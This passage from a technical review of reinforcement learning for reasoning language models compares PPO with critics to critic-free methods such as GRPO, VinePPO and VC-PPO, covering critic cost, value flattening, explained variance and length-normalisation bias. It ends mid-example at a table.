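where clip keeps ρ within the given range and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 at sampling time and has a positive advantage. Updates raise its probability until it passes 0.6, where ρ = 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is flat, so the token contributes no further gradient. With a negative advantage, the same thing happens below 0.4. On the first update after sampling, ρ is 1 for every token and clipping has no effect.

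The advantage A in this formula doesn't have to come from a critic. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the critic's advantages with group-normalised rewards. GRPO worked on long reasoning tasks where ordinary PPO collapsed, so clipping probably didn't cause the collapse. The critic and GAE are more likely causes.

### What a critic costs

The critic is usually about as large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, including the data the optimizer stores for each weight. One of the 80 GB graphics processors they used can't hold that much. By their account, adding the critic doubles the memory needed for training.

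The critic also takes extra computation, with a forward pass over each answer to make its predictions, then a forward and a backward pass to learn from the result. But it doesn't need any additional text from the policy, which is an advantage over methods that replace it with more sampling.

A critic also requires choosing its initial weights, its learning rate, λ, and often a limit on how far its predictions may move in one update. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, used a learning rate four times the policy's and trained the critic alone for 20 batches before the policy started to change. In controlled experiments, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that making ordinary critics larger did not reliably reduce their error, which depended heavily on the random seed.

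### Why PPO made long answers shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, diagnosed one such failure at ByteDance. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.) They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. At first, they set λ = 0.95 and started the critic as a copy of a reward model, both common choices in preference training. Early in training, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on the AIME fell.

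The verifier checked only the final answer and did not reward shorter responses, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. They found that these were systematically higher for tokens near the start of a response than for tokens near the end.

Yuan and colleagues blame the critic's initial weights, which come from a reward model. Reward models are trained only on complete answers, and when given a prefix, they tend to score it lower the more of the answer is missing. A critic that starts from these weights therefore predicts values that rise along the answer, even when the chance of success stays the same. Each rise makes a token look helpful. GAE adds up the rises that follow a token, so early tokens get more false credit because more of the answer follows them. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias toward early tokens leads the model to write shorter answers. They don't explain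 in much detail how it does so, but the shortening stopped once they trained the critic before starting on the policy.

Their second explanation concerns how the critic learns during the run. With λ below 1, many implementations also use GAE to construct the critic's targets, so the target is no longer R. It becomes a weighted average of the critic's own later predictions and the reward:

target(s_t) = (1 − λ)[V̂(s_{t+1}) + λV̂(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(T−t−1) V̂(s_T)] + λ^(T−t) R

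The reward's weight in the critic's target is λ^(T−t). At λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.006 when 100 tokens remain and about 5 × 10⁻²³ when 1,000 remain. The critic's targets for most of a long answer therefore consist almost entirely of its own predictions.

Information about the reward can still travel back in stages, because accurate predictions near the end can serve as targets for earlier ones. But at λ = 0.95, each target draws on predictions only about 20 tokens ahead on average. In an 8,000-token answer, the information would have to pass through about 400 stages, along with any errors picked up on the way. The problem is harder to notice in short answers because they need fewer stages.

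### Training the critic first

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is value pretraining, in which they froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and trained only the critic to predict the actual reward. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic learning the right range of numbers, and then more slowly as it learned which prefixes were promising. They then started ordinary training with the pretrained critic.

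The second change, called Decoupled-GAE, uses two values of λ. The critic uses λ = 1, so its target at every prefix is the actual reward. The policy keeps a smaller λ to reduce noise in its advantages. They reason that a squared-error loss works well with noisy targets, while noisy advantages can harm the policy more.

They also argue that any value function can go into the policy's advantages without adding bias, but this is only true at λ = 1. At smaller λ, errors in the critic's predictions for later tokens bias the gradient, whatever λ the critic was trained with, so the method needs a reasonably accurate critic.

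The paper's headline result, a rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares PPO with a context of about 8,000 tokens to VC-PPO with about 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9% and GRPO reached 35.8%. At 16,000, GRPO reached 38.9%. VC-PPO's gain over GRPO was therefore about 6 points at the shorter context and 10 at the longer one. Its much larger gain over PPO is mostly a recovery from PPO's collapse.

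Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ at the shorter context, with a pretrained critic and the critic's λ fixed at 1:

| Method | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no pretraining | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |

VC-PPO did worse than GRPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. It overtook GRPO only when λ was below 1, so that the critic's predictions at later prefixes partly replaced the reward. This suggests the pretrained critic had learned something useful about unfinished answers. At λ = 0.99, the reward has a weight of 0.37 for a token 100 tokens before the end of the answer, but almost none for a token 1,000 before the end. ByteDance's later recipe, VAPO, sets the policy's λ according to the answer's length.

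Accuracy also depended on the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest pretraining run.

The experiments support the first explanation better than the second. A version of VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE" scored 29.4%, but it probably used λ = 1 for both policy and critic, because its AIME results are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for the policy, both for single answers and for the best of 32. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a smaller λ, and no reported run tests whether a low λ harms the critic by letting a pretrained critic keep learning with λ = 0.95. The reward's weight does shrink as the formula says, but how much this contributed to the collapse remains unclear.

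### Replacing the critic with fresh continuations

VC-PPO tries to give the critic a better start. Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the critic altogether and measured the values directly. Their method, VinePPO, relies on being able to restart text generation from any prefix. It works like this:

1. Sample answers to a prompt as usual and divide each one into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
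2. From the prefix before each step, sample K fresh continuations with the current policy (nine by default).
3. Run the verifier on them. The fraction that succeed is the estimated value at that prefix.
4. Subtract the value before each step from the value after it, using the answer's own reward after the last step. Give every token in the step this difference as its advantage.
5. Update the policy on the original answers with PPO's clipping, and throw the continuations away.

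At the first update after sampling, the resulting gradient is unbiased for any K, but the value estimates are noisy. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.24.

The paper includes one example where the method works well and one where its estimates are noisy. In a problem about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that complete the square received advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six steps received zero. In a problem about adding fractions, one step received −0.3 and the next 0.4, although neither contained a mistake or a useful idea. An estimate that happened to be too low after the first of these steps would explain both numbers.

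#### The audit of the critic

To compare the critic's estimates with VinePPO's, Kazemnejad and colleagues approximated the true values by sampling 256 continuations from each prefix they examined. This keeps the standard error to at most 0.03. Their main analysis used DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems.

A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.05 of this reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training, while VinePPO's was between 70% and 90% throughout. The critic sometimes gave high values to prefixes that almost always led to failure, and low values to ones that almost always led to success.

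The accuracy figures overstate how well both methods do on the hard cases. When a prefix has a true value of 0.5, the closest estimates VinePPO can get from nine continuations are 4/9 and 5/9. Both miss by 0.056, which is too far to count as accurate. VinePPO's high overall score must therefore come largely from prefixes where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, since even a few continuations give an accurate estimate there.

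Kazemnejad and colleagues also ran a test closer to what credit assignment requires. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave the best step the highest value. For most of the run, the critic did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, and it improved only slightly. VinePPO found the best step much more often.

The critic's errors also grew toward the end of an answer, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic partly memorised the early steps, which are similar across answers, and generalised badly to the more varied later ones. VinePPO's sampling gets easier near the end because fewer remaining steps can change the result.

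#### Training results

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used 64 answers per question for every method. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

The extra continuations made each training step slower. On MATH, an average step took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO for the larger model, and 380 against 80 for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy:

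| Model | Reduction in steps | Reduction in wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times | 3.0 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speedup of only about 1.9 times, so the factor of 3.0 may have arisen because the early steps were faster than average.

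VinePPO's accuracy rose as the number of continuations, K, increased from 1 to 3 to 9, and training took less total time even though each step took longer. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which suggests that more of what it learned from each problem transferred to new ones. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the answers more varied, PPO's training diverged but VinePPO's didn't.

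In this comparison, PPO and VinePPO differ in how they compute advantages as well as in the accuracy of their values. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried λ between 0.95 and 1 for PPO and found that 1 worked best, so PPO's advantages were R − V̂(prefix). VinePPO used the change in value from one step to the next. In the four-step example, with a perfect critic, the first formula gives advantages of 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, while the second gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Some of VinePPO's gain may therefore come from the formula. Using the sampled values in R − V(prefix) could separate the two effects.

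The preference for λ = 1 also seems to contradict VC-PPO, where λ = 1 was the worst of the four values tested. Critic quality is a plausible explanation. Using the critic's later predictions in place of the reward helps only if they are informative, and VC-PPO's critic had a separate round of training first. This is only a guess, because the models, answer lengths and problems also differed.

A bigger limitation is that Kazemnejad and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's could run to 32,768 or more. If steps stay the same size, an answer ten times as long has ten times as many steps, and the continuations from each are about ten times as long, so VinePPO has to generate about a hundred times as many tokens. Its greater efficiency than PPO on short answers is therefore little evidence that it would be more efficient on long ones. The audit is more general, because it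 shows that a critic can appear to work well and still fail to distinguish good steps from bad.

### Why explained variance looked healthy

Kazemnejad and colleagues had checked their critic with explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v is the reference value at a prefix, v̂ is the critic's prediction, and v̄ is the average of the reference values. Many training programs use the observed rewards in place of v. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that always predicts the average scores 0. Their critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign that it was well trained. But this measure did not show that PPO's critics ranked next steps almost at random.

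Explained variance pools prefixes from different prompts and answers, so it can be high even when a critic misses how the value changes within each answer. Suppose an answer to a hard problem has true values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and an answer to an easy one has 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. A critic predicts 0.2 throughout the first answer and 0.8 throughout the second. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so the squared errors sum to 0.08. The squared deviations of the true values from their overall average of 0.5 sum to 0.80, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.9.

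This critic's predictions reflect which problem is easier but not how each step changes the value, so the critic misses the one useful step in each answer. Even if its predictions fell by 0.02 where the true value rose by 0.2, it would still score 0.88.

Li, Yan and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real critics and named it value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO at λ = 1 and estimated the true values along individual answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each prefix. The true values often changed sharply from one prefix to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed. As training went on, the critic got better at separating answers that would succeed from those that would fail, but its predictions within each answer became flatter.

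They trace part of this to the shared target. For a single answer, with v̂_t as the prediction at position t and m as the average of those predictions, the loss splits into two parts:

average of (v̂_t − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (v̂_t − m)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the answer. The critic can always reduce its loss on this answer by making its predictions more alike. With enough continuations of every prefix, the true values would still have the lowest average loss, but a critic that sees each prefix only once has little evidence to counteract the pull toward flat predictions. Li, Yan and colleagues point to another cause of flatness. Neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text, so an update at one position tends to move the predictions at nearby positions in the same direction.

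The flattening also occurs outside language models. The same researchers trained critics on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must avoid holes, and compared their predictions with the true values. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics correctly predict if the chance of success rises or falls as an answer progresses. They took 64 prompts with eight answers each and estimated the chance of success at nine points along every answer, using 128 continuations per point. They then compared the changes between neighbouring points with the changes in the critic's predictions. PPO's critic predicted the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the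 chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

Some of those measured changes are just sampling noise, which no critic could predict better than chance. To account for this, Wang and colleagues trained new critics on a fixed policy and kept only changes larger than one standard error. The ordinary critic's accuracy was still only 51.2%. Their improved design reached 53.9%, so much of the problem remained.

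Critics can separate successful answers from failed ones yet evaluate individual steps poorly, possibly because much of the separation comes from the difficulty of the problem. *SPPO* (2026) plotted a critic's predictions for correct and incorrect answers to ten randomly chosen problems. For a given problem, the two sets of curves typically overlapped until the last few tokens, where the final result is already visible. High explained variance near the end of an answer therefore does little to help training, because the decisive steps are over by then.

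Later experiments also found that raising the critic's explained variance need not produce a better policy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a critic with access to information hidden from the policy explained 97% of the variance at the last token, against 53% for an ordinary critic, but accuracy on the validation problems differed by at most 0.9 points. In *T1* (2026), a higher learning rate for the critic made explained variance turn positive at step 30 rather than step 50, but the reward stayed flat. With one method tested in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance was above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had collapsed.

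The measure is more useful for spotting a clearly bad critic. A negative score means the critic predicts worse than a constant. *EVPO* (2026) found that negative scores coincided with noisy updates and poor results on two puzzle games, and that it helped to train the critic first or temporarily replace it with the batch average. Moderately high scores can also be informative when an episode has a few large steps. For agents that decide when to call a tool, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found that assigning credit to individual segments worked better than ordinary GAE once explained variance passed about 0.6.

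Testing whether a critic can assign credit within a long answer requires comparing its predicted changes with measured ones, as Kazemnejad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. This takes a lot of sampling. Wang and colleagues needed about 5.9 million continuations to examine two critics at five checkpoints each, more than the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training run.

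## Why did most reasoning projects stop training a critic?

The first projects to drop the critic did so before anyone had measured how poorly critics rank the steps of a solution. In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics training, mainly to save computing resources. In the same month, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere argued that bootstrapping hurts language model training more than it helps. After R1's success a year later, critic-free training became the usual choice. Teams gave different reasons, some better supported than others.

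### The argument from preference training

PPO comes from a field where policies usually start from random weights. Their returns vary widely, and one bad update can ruin what the policy has learned, so it makes sense to accept some bias from a critic to reduce noise.

When reinforcement learning starts, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already led the language model to put nearly all its probability on a few of the tens of thousands of tokens it could pick at each position. Ahmadian and colleagues infer that the gradient is already fairly stable, so reducing its noise further isn't worth the bias that bootstrapping adds. They also treat the whole answer as one action because the true reward arrives only with the last token.

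They tested the first claim by training Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 or 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1, which involves no bootstrapping, and fell steadily as λ fell. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off did not hurt performance.

They then compared whole methods by having GPT-4 judge each model's answers against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4 preferred. The Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters.

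| Method | Trains a critic? | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| "Vanilla" policy gradient | Yes, as a baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running mean | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The paper's headline result is that REINFORCE-style training beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, though the smallest gap in its table is 2.8. But that range comes from the "vanilla" method, which still trains a critic, sets λ = 1, and removes clipping and the importance ratio. This result is therefore evidence against bootstrapping, and perhaps against clipping, but not against having a critic.

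Removing the critic as well added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. The critic did little harm as a baseline, but it did no better than a running mean of past rewards, which doesn't require a second large network. RLOO added another 5.8 to 8.8 points, though it had the advantage of learning from four answers per prompt.

All of these experiments used a reward model trained on preferences, and the answers were very short. On the Llama dialogues, answers averaged 16.5 tokens with PPO, 47.2 with REINFORCE and 60.6 with four-answer RLOO. PPO's largest deficit is also on these dialogues, and part of it may come from GPT-4 penalising answers for being too short. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones.

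It isn't clear how the argument applies to reasoning models, whose answers can be hundreds of times longer. Longer answers make the gradient noisier, which weakens the claim that noise is not a practical concern. But they also make bootstrapping worse, since at λ = 0.95 the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens.

### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) presents GRPO as using far fewer training resources than PPO. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) also cites that paper for a second reason, that an accurate critic is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the sequence. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) repeats both points. The first version of GRPO used a reward model to score answers, so DeepSeek had dropped the critic before it switched to verifiers.

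The introduction to *DeepSeekMath* lists comparisons between online and offline training, outcome and process rewards, and single-turn and iterative reinforcement learning, but none between GRPO and PPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, gives the paper more credit than these comparisons support when it says DeepSeek showed that the critic could be removed without any loss of performance.

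DeepSeek kept GRPO for its general models V2 and V3, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a critic of the same size would take up about 10.7 terabytes at the 16 bytes per parameter that Kazemnejad and colleagues assumed. That would fill the memory of about 134 graphics processors with 80 GB each.

R1 inherited this method. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, R1-Zero's new idea was to learn reasoning without supervised examples, and the algorithm stayed the same. One of two failed attempts that DeepSeek recorded from early in the project was a tree search guided by a value model. The value model proved hard to train well enough to guide the search.

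DeepSeek published the missing comparison with PPO in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. It trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model, on MATH. PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, a common default, but almost as well with λ = 1. DeepSeek concluded that PPO can compete after tuning, but that the tuning and the extra network make it less practical for large models.

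This matches what Ahmadian and colleagues found on short answers and what Kazemnejad and colleagues found on mathematics. VC-PPO, which pretrains its critic, is the exception. PPO clearly does worse with its default settings, but DeepSeek's result gives little reason to think that a critic used only as a baseline makes the final model worse.

The supplement adds a reason specific to long reasoning. A model that reflects on its work may later retract what it wrote, so an unfinished answer is a poor predictor of the final reward. This makes values harder to learn, but they are still well defined, because a value is an average over everything the model might do next, including correcting itself.

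### Kimi's reasons

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1 and also trained it without a critic, partly for efficiency. Its other reason was that even an accurate critic might discourage useful trial and error. The critic would penalise a wrong step even if the model later noticed the error and reached the right answer. Moonshot wanted the model to learn to do this, so it preferred to reward the whole answer.

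Suppose a wrong step lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, but the model recovers and earns a reward of 1. With a perfect critic, one-step credit is −0.3 for the wrong step and +0.7 in total for the steps that follow. A prompt-level baseline of 0.6 gives every step +0.4, including the wrong one.

But 70% of the answers that take this wrong step will fail, and the prompt-level baseline gives the step −0.6 in each of those. The step's average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as with the critic. Leaving out the critic therefore makes the penalty noisier without reducing it on average. The critic also gives more credit to the recovery, which Moonshot wanted the model to learn. So the argument is a weak reason to avoid an accurate critic, although Moonshot had no guarantee of getting one.

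Kimi's update also has a different derivation from GRPO's, called policy mirror descent. Each round looks for the policy that maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the policy that wrote the answers, π_old. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_old(y | x) e^(R(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

τ log(π*(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) = R(y) − τ log Z

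Training can therefore reduce the squared difference between τ log(π/π_old) and R − τ log Z for each sampled answer. Z is a sum over all possible answers, and a few samples give a poor estimate of it. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* studies a practical version that replaces τ log Z with the mean reward, R̄. On the first update after sampling, π equals π_old, so log(π/π_old) is zero and the update is proportional to (R − R̄)∇log π. This update uses the same group-mean baseline as GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation.

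### How much of GRPO's success came from GRPO?

After DeepSeek released R1, many open projects adopted GRPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) complained in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that these projects often did so without justification. They wrote that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had chosen GRPO for its merits or because the company had used it before.

Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with much simpler methods. The simplest, RAFT, is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers, the verifier removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text. RAFT++ adds the importance ratio and clipping. They trained two models on competition and school mathematics, with four answers per prompt and up to 4,096 tokens per answer, and tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

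| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat PPO by 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.5 on the Llama model. But rejection sampling with clipping also beat PPO and came within a point of GRPO, even though it trained only on correct answers. On these tasks, almost any method that raised the probability of correct answers could achieve most of the improvement.

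Training on wrong answers did help later on. RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ slowed as its model's answers became less varied. Training only on correct answers concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds, so it discovers fewer new ones.

To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE one at a time, using Llama. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest gain. Removing prompts whose four answers were all correct made little difference, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts with only wrong answers. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, is REINFORCE with both the all-wrong and all-correct prompts removed, and it matched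 GRPO.

Part of this result depends on the score for wrong answers. The verifier gave them −1 and REINFORCE had no baseline, so when all four answers in a group were wrong, the update pushed the model away from all of them at full strength. Such a group would have contributed nothing if wrong answers had scored 0. At a success probability of 0.1, about two-thirds of groups of four are all wrong. Scoring answers 1 and −1 is equivalent to scoring them 1 and 0, subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5, and doubling the result. A baseline of 0.5 is bad for a hard prompt, so the experiment mostly shows that GRPO beats REINFORCE with a badly chosen baseline.

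One of their runs also doesn't fit the explanation. Subtracting the group mean sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, which should have the same benefit as removing the group. Yet REINFORCE with only this change got no more reward than REINFORCE without it, and drifted further from the starting model. Something besides the all-wrong groups must have affected these runs.

Clipping was more useful here than in preference training. RAFT with the importance ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping, even if rare, prevents damage from a few very large updates. Ahmadian and colleagues may not have seen this benefit because their policy changed slowly between rounds.

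### Who trains a critic in late 2026?

Most developers that publish their methods still don't train a critic. The best survey of large models is Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), which covers the technical reports of 13 open-weight models that were released between January 2025 and June 2026 and have at least 100 billion parameters. The table combines some of these reports with other disclosures. GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO that treat the importance ratio differently but still compare answers within a group.

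| Developer | Model | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | GSPO |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 3 | 2025 | Variant of GRPO |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | GRPO |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | January 2026 | GSPO |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Group mean, derived from k1.5's method |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | CISPO |

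The Allen Institute had used PPO with a critic for *Tulu 3*, so its choice is a change of method. Moonshot has mostly kept the method it used for k1.5. According to Pan, Kimi K2 used the same objective. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds a rule for ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling, which Moonshot found essential for long tasks with tools.

The newest models are harder to classify. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) with masked importance sampling, which corrects for differences between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them. This correction would work with or without a critic. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens but does not name the algorithm. Pardinas and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models, including Qwen-3.5 and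 GLM-5, often don't disclose their full training recipes.

Some projects kept the critic or brought it back. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reproduction of R1-Zero from early 2025, trained successfully with PPO at λ = 1. ByteDance developed VC-PPO and VAPO, both with critics, in the same months as DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO. The GLM team restored a critic for GLM-5.2 in 2026 as part of the SAO method.

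Closed laboratories disclose little about their algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they train critics. Pan found no details of the training algorithm even for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Public evidence about "most reasoning projects" therefore covers open-weight developers and academics but omits several of the strongest models.

### Cost, simplicity and imitation

Saving memory is the best-documented reason for dropping the critic. GRPO needs extra answers instead, but *What Broke & Why* notes that many teams were already generating them. The saving doesn't depend on whether critics are accurate. It grows with the model, so it matters most to the developers of large models, whose recipes others copy. But a method that saves memory can still need more computation to reach the same accuracy.

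Training without a critic is also simpler, since a critic adds a network, a loss and several settings. Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for training one from a language model, so a team without experience training critics had good reason to avoid them in early 2025. R1 appeared in January, and ByteDance described its fixes for PPO only in March and April. Projects starting just after R1 could therefore choose between ordinary PPO, which often failed on long answers, and GRPO, which had just produced a famous model.

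It is less certain that the critic itself caused those failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, argue that the cause was making several updates on each batch. When they made 2 to 16 updates per batch, the variety of the model's answers either collapsed or kept growing. With a single update on the full batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. Runs with a frozen critic had failed in the same way, so the failure didn't require continued training of the critic. But Li and colleagues used λ = 1 and a model with 4 billion parameters, so their result doesn't explain the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw with λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model.

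Imitation is hard to measure because teams rarely write that they copied a method for convenience. Training software gives some indirect evidence. Pan found that only 37 of 1,598 general methods proposed between January 2025 and June 2026 had reached any of seven open-source training frameworks. GSPO reached one framework three days after publication, and all seven now include it. Users can switch to a method their framework includes by changing a setting or two.

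The frameworks also seem more likely to include methods that make small changes to an existing loss. Among methods published in 2025, 29% of those included in a framework changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight, compared with 9% of the others. Methods that required a new training stage or another model, such as a critic that needs pretraining, made up 26% of those included and 53% of the rest. Thirty-one papers tried to reduce the resources a critic needs, and six of their methods were included in a framework. That rate is much higher than average, though the numbers are small.

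These are only correlations, and a method's presence in a framework doesn't mean anyone uses it. The largest developers also depend less on this software. Pan found that only 4 of the 13 model reports named one of the seven frameworks. The pattern is more relevant to academic groups and smaller companies, which often start from whatever a framework offers.

Several teams arrived at group baselines separately, so imitation can't explain the earliest decisions. Moonshot released k1.5 at the same time as R1, with its own derivation, and Ahmadian and colleagues published in the same month as GRPO's first paper. This suggests that the savings were attractive before there was a successful recipe to copy. Most likely, cost and simplicity started the move away from critics, the failures of default PPO on long answers reinforced it, and R1's success made it nearly universal among open projects. Technical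 superiority over a well-trained critic had little to do with it, because hardly anyone had tried one. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues still listed bootstrapping and off-policy training with critics among the largely unexplored options for language models.

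## What makes critic-free training unstable, and what fixes it?

Removing the critic reduced the compute needed for training but did not make training stable. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. They attributed the gap to shrinking variety in the answers, noisy rewards and unstable updates, and added several corrections to GRPO. Later work found further problems in how software computes token probabilities. Most of these problems also affect PPO because they come from parts of the update it shares with GRPO.

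### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group. Each token in an answer of |y| tokens therefore has a weight proportional to A/|y|, where A is the answer's advantage.

Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, and the wrong ones are 100 and 10,000 tokens long. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, GRPO gives both wrong answers an advantage of −1. It then divides by each answer's length, so each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0001 in the long one. If the same mistake appears in both, the penalty on it is a hundred times weaker in the long answer. The REINFORCE gradient sums over tokens without dividing by length, so it would weight both the same.

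Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing the loss by answer length favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this makes answers shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. The bias shows up in training logs when answers, especially wrong ones, keep getting longer after the reward has levelled off.

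Two corrections are common. Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, sums the loss over each answer's tokens and always divides by the same constant, such as the maximum length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is 12,100 here. Both give the two wrong answers the same weight per token, but DAPO still gives tokens less weight in groups with long answers. If the 10,000-token answer had stopped after 100 tokens, the total would have been 2,200, and DAPO would have given every token in the group 5.5 times as much weight. Dr. GRPO would have given them the same weight as before.

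Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers kept getting longer as the reward leveled off with GRPO, but not with Dr. GRPO, which also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test sets without losing accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both per-answer averaging and the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison can't separate their effects. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and per-answer averaging was one of two that left wrong answers much longer than right ones. Some of the growth in length that researchers have read as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore come from per-answer averaging.

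The division can even make the expected update lower the success rate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an exact example with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0.1 |
| Short success | 1 | 0.1 |
| Long success | 100 | 0.8 |

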